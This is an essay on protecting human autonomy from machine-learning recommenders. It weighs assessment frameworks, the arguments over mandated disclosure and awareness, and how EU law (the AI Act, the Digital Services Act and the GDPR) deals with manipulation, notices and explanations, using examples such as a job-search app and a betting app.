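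Laitinen and Sahlgren call such standards "ought-to-be" norms, in contrast to the "ought-to-do" norms that apply to people. To work out what a machine ought to be like, they first ask what a person in its place would owe to those affected. A human job adviser ought not to manipulate Ana into taking a post, so a job recommender ought to be a system that doesn't manipulate her either. The recommender can't take on that duty, so the duty falls to the people who can make it that kind of system. Laitinen and Sahlgren divide responsibility for AI systems among engineers, sellers, users, maintenance staff and legislators. Responsibility for clocks and watches is divided similarly. Clockmakers ought to make clocks that work, sellers ought to warn customers about unreliable ones, and friends who arrange to meet ought to mention that their watches are slow.

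Their argument holds even if machines someday become moral agents. They accept that experts disagree about this, and say that such a machine would have duties of its own. Until then, nobody at the employment office can excuse a decision by saying that the algorithm chose it.

If responsibility is spread this widely, though, questioning only practitioners leaves out many of the people who share it. Ana's developers may rank by the chance of an interview because a minister promised to get more people into work by the spring. They can report that goal but may have no power to change it. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues themselves warned in their 2022 paper that practitioners may lack the background to recognise the social effects of limiting what people see.

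A later version deals with this by making management, business teams, developers and designers share responsibility for a framework of 39 questions. *Asking the Right Questions* (2025), by Subías-Beltrán, Unceta and colleagues, presents the framework. Esade, the Spanish business school where two of the researchers work, also describes it in the article *AI governance must ask the right questions to protect human autonomy*. Involving managers is a clear improvement, since they usually choose the measure of success. But when four groups share a question, each may leave it to the other three, so somebody still has to sign each answer.

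### No scores, no outside check and no trial

The fourteen questions have no scores or thresholds, and none of the possible answers counts as a failure. A company could truthfully report that its app plays videos by default, can't delete anyone's data and contains components that nobody has examined, and still launch it.

The answers also come from the developers themselves. Several questions are about how they check something, such as the effect of defaults or whether the data are representative, which makes bluffing harder. But a team that has never studied whether its app changes how users see themselves may sincerely but wrongly answer that it doesn't.

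Subías-Beltrán and colleagues also don't report a trial, so there is no evidence yet that teams who use the questions build better systems. A trial would not be very difficult. Researchers could give twenty teams the same brief, give half of them the questions, and ask outsiders to look for harms in the twenty designs without knowing which teams had the questions. They could also test whether two people who put the questions to the same team find the same problems.

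The lack of scores is the easiest of these weaknesses to defend, because the questions are meant to help locate problems rather than measure their severity. Beauchamp and Childress's threshold for an autonomous choice varies with the decision, so the same default setting may be harmless in a music player and serious in a loan app. A total score would also let a company offset a hidden restriction on people's options with high marks for data deletion. In 2022, Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warned that checklists alone cannot assess ethics, and a pass mark would encourage companies to rely on the questions alone.

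The questions also take little effort, and a team can use them when its system is only a plan, so they seem well worth an afternoon for a team that wants to find problems. But if a company would prefer not to find any, someone outside it has to see the answers and be able to act on them.

### The Fraunhofer assessment catalogue

A more formal procedure already existed. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) presents an assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation, first published in German in 2021. The catalogue is for independent assessors as well as developers, and one of its six main topics is "autonomy and control".

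The developers first rate the need for protection as low, medium or high, according to how strongly the system influences people's ability to perceive a situation or act. An app that identifies bird calls rates low, and the autonomy assessment ends there. A news feed personalised from past reading rates medium. Software that helps decide university admissions without the applicants' knowledge rates high.

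For medium and high ratings, the developers then state how independently the system acts. The catalogue has four levels, from a system that cannot start anything without a person's confirmation to one that people can only choose to use or not. The developers must justify the level they chose and document their precautions, including a way for people to complain, a named body to evaluate the complaints, and plans for shutting down all or part of the system. Users must also learn about the business model behind the system. The assessment ends with a verdict on whether the remaining risk is negligible, acceptable or unacceptable.

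Unlike the fourteen questions, the catalogue can produce a negative result. It also consistently covers "affected persons" as well as users, so the defendant in the reoffending example would have somewhere to complain. But its categories depend on judgement. For example, the medium rating is for influence that is strong but temporary and carries acceptable risk. Ana may depend on the job app for months, which suggests a high rating, but the employment office could argue that she is free to look elsewhere. The assessment also starts from documents the developers write, although an auditor can use them to plan independent tests.

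The catalogue deals less well with the narrowing of options. Poretschkin and colleagues give personalised recommendations as an example of the level at which people have a comprehensive overview of what the system does and can intervene at any time. Ana can reject any of her ten vacancies, but she has no overview of the hundreds that the app's categories excluded. Developers must consider which options their system might restrict, but the autonomy chapter ties none of its precautions specifically to the data or the model, where the restriction in Ana's case arises. Poretschkin and colleagues also leave out deskilling at work, which they consider beyond the catalogue's scope.

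The two methods are therefore more useful together. The employment office could put the fourteen questions to its developers while the occupational categories are still easy to change, and add another about what the ranking maximises and who decided that. It could then use the catalogue to set up and test a complaints process before launch, so that when Ana reports never seeing a bookkeeping job, her complaint reaches someone with the authority to change the categories.

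## The argument for raising awareness through regulation

Ana could complain about her list because she had just qualified as a bookkeeper and noticed that it had no bookkeeping jobs. Another warehouse manager, who would make a good bookkeeper but has never thought of it, would see the same ten vacancies and find nothing wrong. His case suggests an argument for laws that make people aware of such influence.

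### The argument in five steps

1. A choice is autonomous only if the person substantially understands it and is free from controlling influence.
2. Machine-learning systems influence people's choices, often without their noticing.
3. Nobody can decline, contest or consent to an influence they don't know about.
4. Companies that profit from the influence have little reason to reveal it.
5. So the law should make sure that people learn about it.

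This argument is reconstructed mostly from two papers by Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona. They come close to stating the first two steps. Their definition of autonomy resembles step 1, and in 2022 Subías-Beltrán and colleagues warned that the owners of these systems may discover what kind of push will convince someone of an idea. They support a weaker version of step 3, that knowing who gains from a system lets people respond if they disagree.

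Step 4 of the argument is that many powerful interests benefit when people neglect their autonomy. This isn't quite a claim about secrecy, but *Notice After Notice-and-Consent* (Susser, 2019) gives it some support by citing research on financial disclosure, which found that firms typically reveal no more than regulation requires.

Step 5 is entirely a reconstruction. The Barcelona researchers call for a "literate and informed society", and in 2025 Subías-Beltrán and colleagues offered their fourteen questions partly to raise awareness, but they don't say that the law should inform the public. Their clearest proposal for a legal rule would require recommenders to show users varied options, which would help the other warehouse manager even if he never heard of the rule.

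Step 3 is true of consent but too strong for the rest. A journalist who discovers the missing occupations can contest their omission on behalf of people who don't know that software ranks their vacancies. So step 3 shows only that somebody has to know, while step 5 is about people in general. Much of the disagreement about awareness is about who should know.

### Who needs to know what

At the employment office, regulation could raise awareness among the developers, the advisers who use the app with jobseekers, the jobseekers, and the public, which pays for the office. Each group could learn that a system is at work, how it steers people, what they can do about it, or what society should delegate to such systems. The table shows how strong the case is for informing each group about each of these.

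| | That a system is at work | How it steers | What they can do | What society should delegate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | They already know | Strong, since they can change it | Strong, if managers allow changes | Same as for other citizens |
| Advisers | They usually know | Strong, since each adviser sees many people | Strong, if they have time | Fairly strong, since they see the results |
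| Jobseekers | Strong, and cheap to meet | Strong if it could change their choice | Strong if a real alternative exists | Same as for other citizens |
| The public | Weak for any one system | Strong in outline, weak in detail | Moderate, mainly voting and campaigning | Strong |

The first three steps of the argument hardly apply to developers, because the app isn't steering their choices. Developers need to know about the occupational categories because they can change them for every jobseeker at once.

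An adviser who knows the app ranks only one occupation can suggest others to hundreds of people, but only if she has time. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues (2022) advise developers to assume that the person overseeing a system will do very little. They add that an employee in that role may face pressure to withhold information from the public.

The notice "software chose these vacancies" is easy for a jobseeker to read but not very useful. "This list contains only warehouse jobs" might prompt a manager who is looking for work to search elsewhere. The Barcelona researchers give a similar example of a news service that tells readers whether it recommends an article because it matches their interests or because it takes a different view from theirs. Telling people they may object to a list of vacancies is pointless if the employment office has no other list to offer.

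The 2025 paper ends with the question of how much autonomy people want to delegate to AI. Voters have as much right to answer it as engineers do, including voters who aren't looking for work and so have nothing to consent to. They can answer it without knowing about occupational categories, as long as they have a rough idea of what such apps do well and badly.

### From needing to know to a legal duty

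Even if an autonomous choice requires understanding, it doesn't follow that the law should supply it. People also decide badly without sleep, but no law requires shops to check that their customers are rested. A piano teacher shapes her pupils' tastes and doesn't have to disclose it. Scale is part of the reason to treat machine learning differently, since a piano teacher has perhaps thirty pupils and one ranking rule can affect millions of people. McKenna and Hartzog (2026), in *Taking Scale Seriously in Technology Law*, point out that technologies affecting only a few people would be less worthy of this kind of regulation.

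The argument also depends on people having no other way to get the information, and sometimes they do have one. Researchers found out what Twitter's ranking amplified by comparing feeds, without any explanation from the company. But the auditors who read X's published code couldn't find the real weights, and no user could have worked them out by being more attentive. A legal duty to disclose is easiest to justify for information that only the company has. The company could meet that duty by informing a regulator, so it doesn't follow that every user should receive a notice.

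Knowledge may also leave the balance of power unchanged. In *A Right to Constructive Optimization*, Naudts, Helberger and colleagues (2025) draw on the philosophers Iris Marion Young and Philip Pettit, for whom interference is arbitrary when it ignores the interests or opinions of those affected. On this view, people lose self-determination when someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does. An explanation of the ranking wouldn't change the office's power over Ana, so Naudts and colleagues want people to have a say in what such systems optimise. They are right that an explanation isn't enough, but Ana would still need one, because she can't argue for a different goal until she knows the current one.

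### Solove's objection about countless notices

The law professor Daniel Solove doubts that individuals can do much with such information. His *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) criticises privacy law for giving people rights over their data and then treating their consent as permission for nearly anything. Too many organisations collect data for anyone to deal with each one. Harm often comes from combining data that looks innocent separately, and people can't weigh up uses they can't foresee. Another version of his abstract, quoted in Public Citizen's *Solove Paper on Privacy Self-Management vs. Paternalism*, adds that even well-informed and rational people would fail to manage their own privacy. If so, informing people better won't solve the problem.

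Susser reports a 2008 estimate that the average person would need 244 hours a year to read every relevant privacy policy they encountered online. That is about six working weeks, and the estimate doesn't include time to understand the policies.

The objection applies only partly to recommenders. Most people use far fewer feeds than websites, so reading one short notice for each feed would take them a few minutes. But if every recommendation came with an explanation, someone who sees 300 posts a day and spends five seconds on each explanation would need 25 minutes a day to read them.

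Solove's point about combination is harder to answer. Each poker stream in the gambler's feed may be harmless, and he couldn't learn from an accurate explanation of any one of them how a year of them might affect him. A monthly summary of what the feed has shown him would probably be more useful than 300 explanations a day.

Solove still calls individual control a necessary part of regulation, though it can't do everything lawmakers ask of it, and he worries that paternalistic rules deny people's freedom even more directly than empty consent does. A decade later he was more pessimistic. *Kafka in the Age of AI and the Futility of Privacy as Control* (Solove and Hartzog, 2024) predicts that people will embrace harmful technologies despite warnings and hand back any control over their data. This goes too far as a general claim about people. In the smartphone experiment described earlier, participants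 with a tool for limiting their own apps used those apps less. The tool was convenient and applied to all the apps they chose to limit, so they didn't have to decide again each time they opened one.

### The case against mandated disclosure

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, more broadly criticise all laws that require an expert party to give ordinary people standard information, on subjects ranging from mortgages to surgery. They imagine Chris Consumer, who reads every disclosure he receives. He starts with the warnings on his pills and his toaster. At work he reads 3,350 words of terms before checking the sports scores, and in the evening he falls asleep over the papers for refinancing his house.

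Any of these texts might help Chris if he had only one decision to make. Reading all of them would take up his day, which is why most people ignore them. Ben-Shahar and Schneider call this the accumulation problem. It affects even a well-written notice about a job app, because a jobseeker has dozens of other notices to read.

They doubt that simpler wording or better education would help much. One sophisticated attempt at a simple guide for prostate cancer patients still needed a seventh-grade reading level, which would exclude roughly half the population. Only about 15 percent of people who leave investment seminars planning to change their investments do so. Continuing education for doctors also has a discouraging record, partly because it relies heavily on conferences. This suggests that an annual lecture may do little to train developers and advisers.

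Disclosure can also do harm. Compulsory warnings may crowd out information that people need more, such as how to take a medicine properly. People with the education to use written information gain the most from it, so disclosure can widen the gap between them and everyone else.

Ben-Shahar (2014) concludes in *More Than You Wanted to Know* that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed". The 2010 paper doesn't support such a sweeping claim. It describes hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows, which seem to have influenced customers and led restaurants to become cleaner. Customers can read the grade in a second, and nearly all of them want clean food. A single grade for a recommender would be much harder to devise because users want different things from it. A notice such as "This list contains only warehouse jobs" is closer to a hygiene grade, since it gives a jobseeker one fact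 to act on immediately.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider observe that people facing a difficult choice usually want advice, not data. That is a good reason to inform Ana's adviser thoroughly and let the adviser suggest bookkeeping. But Ben-Shahar and Schneider's examples of useful help include Amazon and Netflix ratings, and a recommender's suggestions are also advice. People who rely on these suggestions don't have to work through the information themselves, though they then need some assurance that the advice serves their interests.

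### Whose responsibility it becomes

If the betting app discloses how it times its offers, and the gambler bets anyway and loses his rent, the company can then say that it warned him.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that mandated disclosure inherently moves choice, and with it risk and responsibility, onto the less expert party. Their example comes from American contract law, where courts can refuse to enforce an oppressive term, often on the ground that the seller hid it. If the seller has handed over the required form, the term is no longer hidden and the customer may lose that protection. Solove and Hartzog add that people often blame themselves when companies use their data in harmful ways.

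Susser responds by separating notice from consent. Consent usually waives a right, so it requires a deep understanding that no notice can provide. A notice that waives no rights can be useful even if it is short and incomplete. The law could therefore require the betting company to disclose its timing without accepting that disclosure as a defence if the timing is exploitative. Solove has moved in a similar direction, arguing in Schneier on Security's *Dan Solove on Privacy Regulation* (2024) that consent to data use is mostly a fiction, so it should confer less legitimacy and the law should supplement it with duties on organisations.

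This answers the charge in principle, but it may not hold up politically. Ben-Shahar and Schneider warn that legislators who have passed a disclosure law may consider the job done. Susser assumes that notices will operate alongside substantive rules that already protect people from clear harms, but he also doubts that the United States will pass such rules and says it would be imprudent to give up notices in the meantime. If the rules are never passed, notices will give companies the cover that he admits is a risk. Some users already assume that a website protects them because it has a privacy policy.

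### What notices can do without consent

Susser lists several uses for notices that don't require consent. A notice can alert people that they have some other right to assert, for instance when software has stopped their welfare benefits. Writing one can also lead a company to change its practices. After a 1999 US law required financial institutions to explain how they shared customers' data, many investigated their own practices for the first time, and many decided to change some of them. Their customers benefited even if they never read the notices. The developers of Ana's app might likewise see the problem with their occupational categories when they tried to describe them.

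Regulators and campaign groups can also read notices, with help from lawyers and technical experts. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that consumer groups can get what they need without a legal mandate, often by testing products. That may be true of products like blenders, but a ranking that differs for every user and changes constantly is much harder to test, and testing doesn't reveal its weights.

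### Awareness and collective choice

Solove, like Ben-Shahar and Schneider, mostly asks whether information helps a person make their own decision. But Subías-Beltrán and colleagues call protecting autonomy a collective matter, and some harms are beyond any one person's control. Naudts and colleagues imagine a news recommender that shows a cultural minority only as violent or criminal. A reader who learns this can leave the service, but that does very little for the minority. To change the recommender, people have to know enough to object together or support a law.

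The history of smoking gives this reply some support, although Ben-Shahar and Schneider use it to argue the opposite. They credit the fall in smoking mainly to higher taxes, bans in offices and restaurants, and social pressure, and they doubt that warning labels did much. But they also say that growing medical and social recognition of the harm was central. Restaurant bans were plausibly easier to pass once most people believed that smoke was dangerous, whether or not they had read the labels.

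Governments pass plenty of technical safety rules that few voters have heard of, so public backing isn't always necessary. It matters more when a rule would restrict something profitable and popular, such as autoplay. Even then, the argument is stronger for published audits, journalism and school lessons than for another pop-up. The information also needs to be balanced, because voters who wrongly believe that feeds control everyone's politics may demand rules that take away useful services.

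### What research ethics adds

Medical research relies on outside review as well as the subject's understanding, so a volunteer who misunderstands the consent form still has some protection. In the United States, an independent board must approve most publicly funded research on human beings before it starts, and it can reject a study whose risks are too high for its likely benefits, even if people would volunteer for it.

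A similar board could review a betting company's plan to let software choose when to tempt its customers. The gambler wouldn't need to know that the board existed, but its members would need to understand the system very well. Independent review therefore still requires awareness, though only from the few people whose job is to assess the system.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticize research boards, whose main function they describe as supervising what researchers disclose to subjects. They report that boards can demand twenty-page consent forms, and that one fairly modest research programme spent 17 percent of its budget dealing with its board. This suggests that review can turn into paperwork, but the part worth copying is the power to refuse a dangerous study, and nothing here shows that power to be worthless.

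Reviewing platforms the way boards review medical studies would be difficult. A medical study has a written plan and an end date, while a platform may change its ranking every week. A board could not review every change, but it could review the important ones, such as a new measure of success or a feature aimed at children.

### Bans, defaults and design duties

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, tell policymakers to work out which problems need meaningful regulation and then what kind would help. Solove proposes hard limits on the worst practices and softer default rules that people can bargain around. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Kafka Can Teach Us About Privacy in the Age of AI*, Hartzog also wants substantive duties on companies and baseline protection for everyone. In the examples so far, such measures would protect many people who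 know nothing about them.

| Measure | Example | Harm it prevents without users' awareness | Who still has to know something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | No betting offers timed for a user's weak moments | Exploitation that almost nobody would accept | Regulators, to detect it |
| Protective default | Autoplay off until the user turns it on | Overuse by people who never open the settings | Users who want to change it |
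| Design duty | Job lists must include other suitable occupations | Narrowed options that users can't see | Whoever decides which occupations are suitable |

A ban suits the betting app because warnings are least effective when the gambler most needs them. But bans require clear definitions. Subías-Beltrán and colleagues ask whether banning all manipulative platforms would mean shutting down every recommender system, and they warn that a fixed list of banned practices may soon be outdated.

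Defaults are better for features that some people want and others regret. The European Parliament has proposed a "digital right not to be disturbed", under which services would start with all attention-seeking features off and users could easily turn them on, perhaps after a warning. Someone cooking to an album could switch autoplay on once. But a company could pester users until they turned the features on, so a rule would have to limit that too.

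Design duties work best when a system leaves out options, since people can't easily look for something they don't know exists. The Barcelona researchers' proposal for varied recommendations is one such duty. It would help the warehouse manager more than a notice would, although somebody would have to decide how varied his list should be.

Susser therefore sensibly puts rules first, for harms that hardly anyone would choose, and notices second, for matters on which people reasonably differ. The cancer patient's choice between two treatments is one of these matters, because regulators cannot write a rule that settles how she should weigh survival against disability.

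## What the law says about autonomy and awareness

Susser wants rules against serious harms and notices for other matters, and EU law on AI already has both. The AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, bans some forms of manipulation and requires companies to tell people about certain systems. It also has an article on AI literacy, meaning the skills and understanding people need to use AI in an informed way and to know its risks. This article comes closest to a general duty to raise awareness, and legislators weakened it in July 2026.

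Most duties in the Act fall on providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, who use it in their work. The employment office that runs Ana's job app is a deployer. Ana is an "affected person", and the Act requires much less explanation for her than for the office's staff.

### How Article 4 changed

From 2 February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They had to consider what these people already knew and whom the system would affect. The European Commission published more than 40 examples of how companies and public bodies did this, but warned that copying one did not automatically count as compliance.

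On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to drop the duty, as part of a package to simplify the Act. Under the proposed text, the Commission and national governments would only "encourage" firms to take such measures (William Fry, *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals*, 2025). The EU's two data-protection bodies recommended keeping the firms' duty and argued that any new duty on governments should complement it, not replace it (EDPB and EDPS, 2026).

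In March 2026, the European Parliament voted 569 to 45 for a middle position. According to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, firms would have to help improve their staff's AI literacy, while the Commission and governments would support literacy "within society and the wider population".

The final law kept only the first half of this. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, firms must take measures "to support the development of AI literacy" of their staff and others who operate AI for them. They need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of literacy. The Commission and governments must support the firms' efforts, and the Commission must publish practical examples. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) says the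 new wording follows Parliament's almost word for word, which is true of the firms' duty, but the article no longer mentions the wider population.

The regulation softens the duty because, according to its preamble, a strict one would not suit every kind of firm and would burden small firms in particular. The first reason has some merit. A bakery that uses a chatbot to write its newsletter doesn't need much training, and an owner who can't tell what "sufficient" means may pay a consultant for an unnecessary course. But the old article already told firms to consider the context, so the Commission could have reassured such firms with guidance and kept the stricter duty for everyone else.

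The difference in wording could matter at the employment office. Suppose the office gives its advisers a one-hour webinar, and half of them still believe that the app searches all occupations. Under the old text, an inspector could have asked whether their knowledge was sufficient and whether the office had done its best. Under the new text, the office can reply that it took a measure and did not guarantee a result. The inspector could still object that a general webinar ignored the context in which the advisers work, which the law still requires the office to consider.

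According to Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, formal enforcement of the literacy duty began on 2 August 2026, six days after the softer version took effect. Inspectors have probably not yet questioned anyone about compliance.

Penalties are uneven too. The Act's list of offences with EU-wide maximum fines omits Article 4, so the employment office's penalty would depend on national law. But the Commission's AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching any applicable provision. It supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A large social media company that did nothing about its staff's AI literacy could therefore face a heavy fine under EU law.

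### What remains on public awareness

The rest of the Act has a few provisions on what the public knows. They appear in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the amended law.

The definition of AI literacy covers affected persons such as Ana, as well as providers and deployers, and includes awareness of AI's opportunities, risks and possible harms. But the definition imposes no duty, and Article 4 applies only to the people who operate a system. It mentions affected persons only as a factor to consider when training those operators.

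Under Article 66, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, where national governments are represented, may support the Commission in promoting "AI literacy, public awareness and understanding" of AI's benefits, risks and safeguards, and of people's rights. This is the Act's clearest reference to public awareness, but it doesn't require the Board to act and sets no deadline or target. Article 95 tells the AI Office and governments to facilitate voluntary codes of conduct, which can include promoting AI literacy, particularly among people who develop, operate or use AI.

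The Act will also create a public database of high-risk systems. Few jobseekers will search it, but a journalist could use it to find out which systems public offices have registered. The Commission had proposed letting providers skip registration if they judged that a system in a high-risk area was not itself high-risk. The EDPB and EDPS warned that this would tempt providers to claim the exemption to avoid scrutiny. The final law still requires these providers to register, but they have to enter less information.

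So the Act requires nobody to make the general public aware of how AI influences them. One defence is that the EU's treaties leave education mainly to national governments. The Commission can still fund courses and campaigns, and its 2025 action plan for AI stresses raising awareness and "fostering dialogue on AI for all". But a later Commission can drop a plan much more easily than a legal duty.

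### The ban on manipulation and its harm threshold

Bans can protect people who know nothing about a system. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, starting with harmful manipulation and the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both bans have applied since 2 February 2025. Violations can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

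The ban on manipulation has several conditions, and a system must meet all of them:

- It uses subliminal techniques, or techniques that are "purposefully manipulative or deceptive".
- The aim or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

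Suppose the betting company that timed its offer for the gambler's weakest hour operates in the EU. If he bets and loses his rent, the second and third conditions are plausibly met, and the harm is probably significant. The company's best defence is that it didn't act "purposefully", since its software found the hour and no employee chose it. A regulator could answer that employees set the software to maximise bets and kept using it once they saw how it worked. The rule is harder to apply to a flattering chatbot, because its developers may have been trying to reduce the flattery.

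The second ban, which doesn't include the word "purposefully", covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again with a threshold of significant harm. The man's tiredness is not listed. His lawyers could argue that a gambling disorder is a disability, or that debt puts him in a specific economic situation, but the text leaves both points unclear.

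This law differs from the bioethical principle mainly in its harm threshold. For Beauchamp and Childress, controlling someone's decision infringes their autonomy even if it does them no other harm. The physician's lie to the man with cancer infringed his autonomy even though it may have comforted him. The Act allows a company to manipulate someone into watching a film they would not have chosen, because nobody suffers significant harm.

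A threshold of significant harm makes sense because definitions of manipulation differ, and without it the manipulation ban might cover much ordinary advertising. But the threshold may miss small harms that add up. If an app manipulates 100,000 people into losing €15 more a month, perhaps none of them suffers significant harm, yet together they lose an extra €1.5 million a month. The ban mentions significant harm to a "group of persons", so a regulator could perhaps count the total, but a company would certainly contest that.

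The 2026 regulation added another ban, which applies from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The preamble lists personal autonomy among the things such images violate. The images take away a person's control over how others depict them, and no notice to viewers could restore it.

### Notices and explanations

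Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Deployers must tell people when a system is reading their emotions and must disclose deepfakes. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) says they cover products that talk to users, generate content, or score emotions or biometrics, whether or not the system is high-risk. On that summary, they do not cover an ordinary ranked feed, which does none of these things.

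Such a notice protects someone who would otherwise think they were talking to a person. It does little for a man who asks a chatbot whether his colleagues are plotting against him. He already knows it is a chatbot, and would need to know that it tends to agree with its users.

Other rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas including education, recruitment, credit and law enforcement. Deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them, and employers must tell workers before using one on them. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the new regulation postponed them to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

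Article 86 adds a right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must explain what role the system played and the main elements of the decision. The postponement does not include this article, so it formally applies from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk apply only from December 2027, and a deployer could argue that until then there are no high-risk decisions to explain.

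| AI Act provision | Who must act | Who benefits, and how | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on harmful manipulation | Providers and deployers | Everyone, without having to know anything | 2 February 2025 |
| Article 4 on literacy | Providers and deployers | Staff get support to learn about AI | 2 February 2025; softer version from 27 July 2026 |
| Notice of talking to AI | Providers | Users learn that it is AI | 2 August 2026 |
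| Notice of a high-risk system | Deployers | People facing a decision learn that AI is in use | 2 December 2027 |
| Right to an explanation | Deployers | People harmed by a decision learn the AI's role in it | 2 August 2026, but uncertain before December 2027 |

Ana may have to wait longer. It isn't clear that her app is high-risk. Annex III includes systems for recruitment and for placing targeted job advertisements, which is similar to deciding which vacancies she sees. The office could reply that the app helps her choose a job rather than helping employers choose candidates. Even if the app is high-risk, systems already on the market before December 2027 are exempt until their design changes significantly, and those intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply. Ana is 52, so she could be 55 or 56 before the office has to tell her that AI is choosing her vacancies.

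The cancer patient choosing between two treatments may get neither the notice nor the explanation. The two provisions cover only Annex III, which includes emergency triage and eligibility for public healthcare but not the ranking of treatments. Software that counts as high-risk because it is part of a medical device comes under a different annex, whose rules apply from 2 August 2028. Her doctor still has the ordinary duty to inform her, so the gap matters less for her than for someone with no professional to ask.

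The rules for high-risk systems include two stronger measures that don't depend on the public. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, a stricter requirement than the new Article 4. Providers must also record what a system "is designed to optimise for" in technical documents for the authorities. The fourteen questions that Subías-Beltrán and colleagues put to developers don't cover this. An inspector who read these documents could learn that a job app maximises interviews, and why it leaves out other occupations. The postponement also applies to both measures.

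### Feeds under the Digital Services Act

Annex III doesn't cover social media feeds unless they are intended to influence votes. The main EU law on feeds is the Digital Services Act of 2022. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and to other online platforms since February 2024, with exemptions for small companies.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms, in plain language, the main criteria their recommender systems use and why some matter more than others. If platforms offer a choice of rankings, users must be able to switch between them easily from the place where the ranking appears. Under Article 38, platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one version of each recommender that does not rely on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

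A company can meet the disclosure duty without publishing exact weights. The gambler might learn from his platform's terms that viewing time matters a great deal, but not how much weight his own later judgement of a video gets relative to viewing time. The feed without profiling doesn't have to be chronological or the default. It could rank posts by general popularity, so it may still include poker.

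The Digital Services Act covers platforms that publish material from their users, so it probably doesn't cover the streaming service in the earlier example, which licenses its films. If so, the viewer who picked the fourth film has no right under the Act to a different ranking.

In 2025 a Dutch court ruled on the right to an alternative feed. Bits of Freedom, a digital rights group, complained that Facebook and Instagram made the option hard to find and returned users to the profiled feed when they closed the app or moved to another section. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court treated this switch back as a serious interference with users' autonomy. It ordered Meta to make the option easy to reach and to keep it on once a user had chosen it, with a penalty of €100,000 a day, up to €5 million, if Meta failed to comply.

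This was an interim ruling for users in the Netherlands, and Meta said it would appeal. The reasoning is still important because the court recognised that having to repeat a choice can make it ineffective. Meta had offered users a choice, and they could in principle have made it again every day.

Enforcement has since turned to design. In February 2026 the Commission announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations breached the Digital Services Act. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, including children, and suggested changes such as effective screen-time breaks. The finding is not final, and TikTok can contest it. It rests on the duty of very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, which protects users whether or not they have read the platform's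 terms. If the Commission prevails, TikTok may have to change these features, not just disclose them.

The two Acts overlap on large platforms. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the AI Office supervises AI built into these platforms, but regulators are to look first at the risk assessments and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. This should save companies from describing the same ranking system twice, but it also means regulators will usually read the company's own account of a feed's risks first.

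### Automated decisions and the 2025 ruling

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, in force across the EU since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions where a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result.

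A refused loan clearly counts as a significant effect, and a film recommendation doesn't. The betting offer is less certain. EU data-protection authorities have advised that targeted advertising can sometimes have significant effects, for example when someone in financial difficulty repeatedly sees offers of expensive loans. A betting offer timed for when a gambler is least able to resist it looks similar.

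The word "solely" weakens the rule, because a company can add an employee who approves every decision. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this gap in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, even if a bank clerk signs the refusal.

In February 2025 the court ruled on what people can learn about such decisions. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. The data-protection regulation gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the court held that the company must explain which of the person's data it used and how, in a way that she can understand. A complex formula is not enough, but telling her how far different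 data would have changed the result may be. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to a court or data-protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

An explanation of that kind is useful because a person can check it. Suppose a lender requires a score of 60 and an applicant has 54, because the records show two missed payments at 5 points each. If the lender tells her, "Without the missed payments, your score would have been 64 and we would have accepted you," she knows what to dispute if one of the payments wasn't hers, though removing only that one would raise her score to 59, still too low. She could not work this out from a page of equations. But she can't learn from the explanation whether 60 is a fair threshold or whether missed payments should count so much, and the ruling gives her no say in either.

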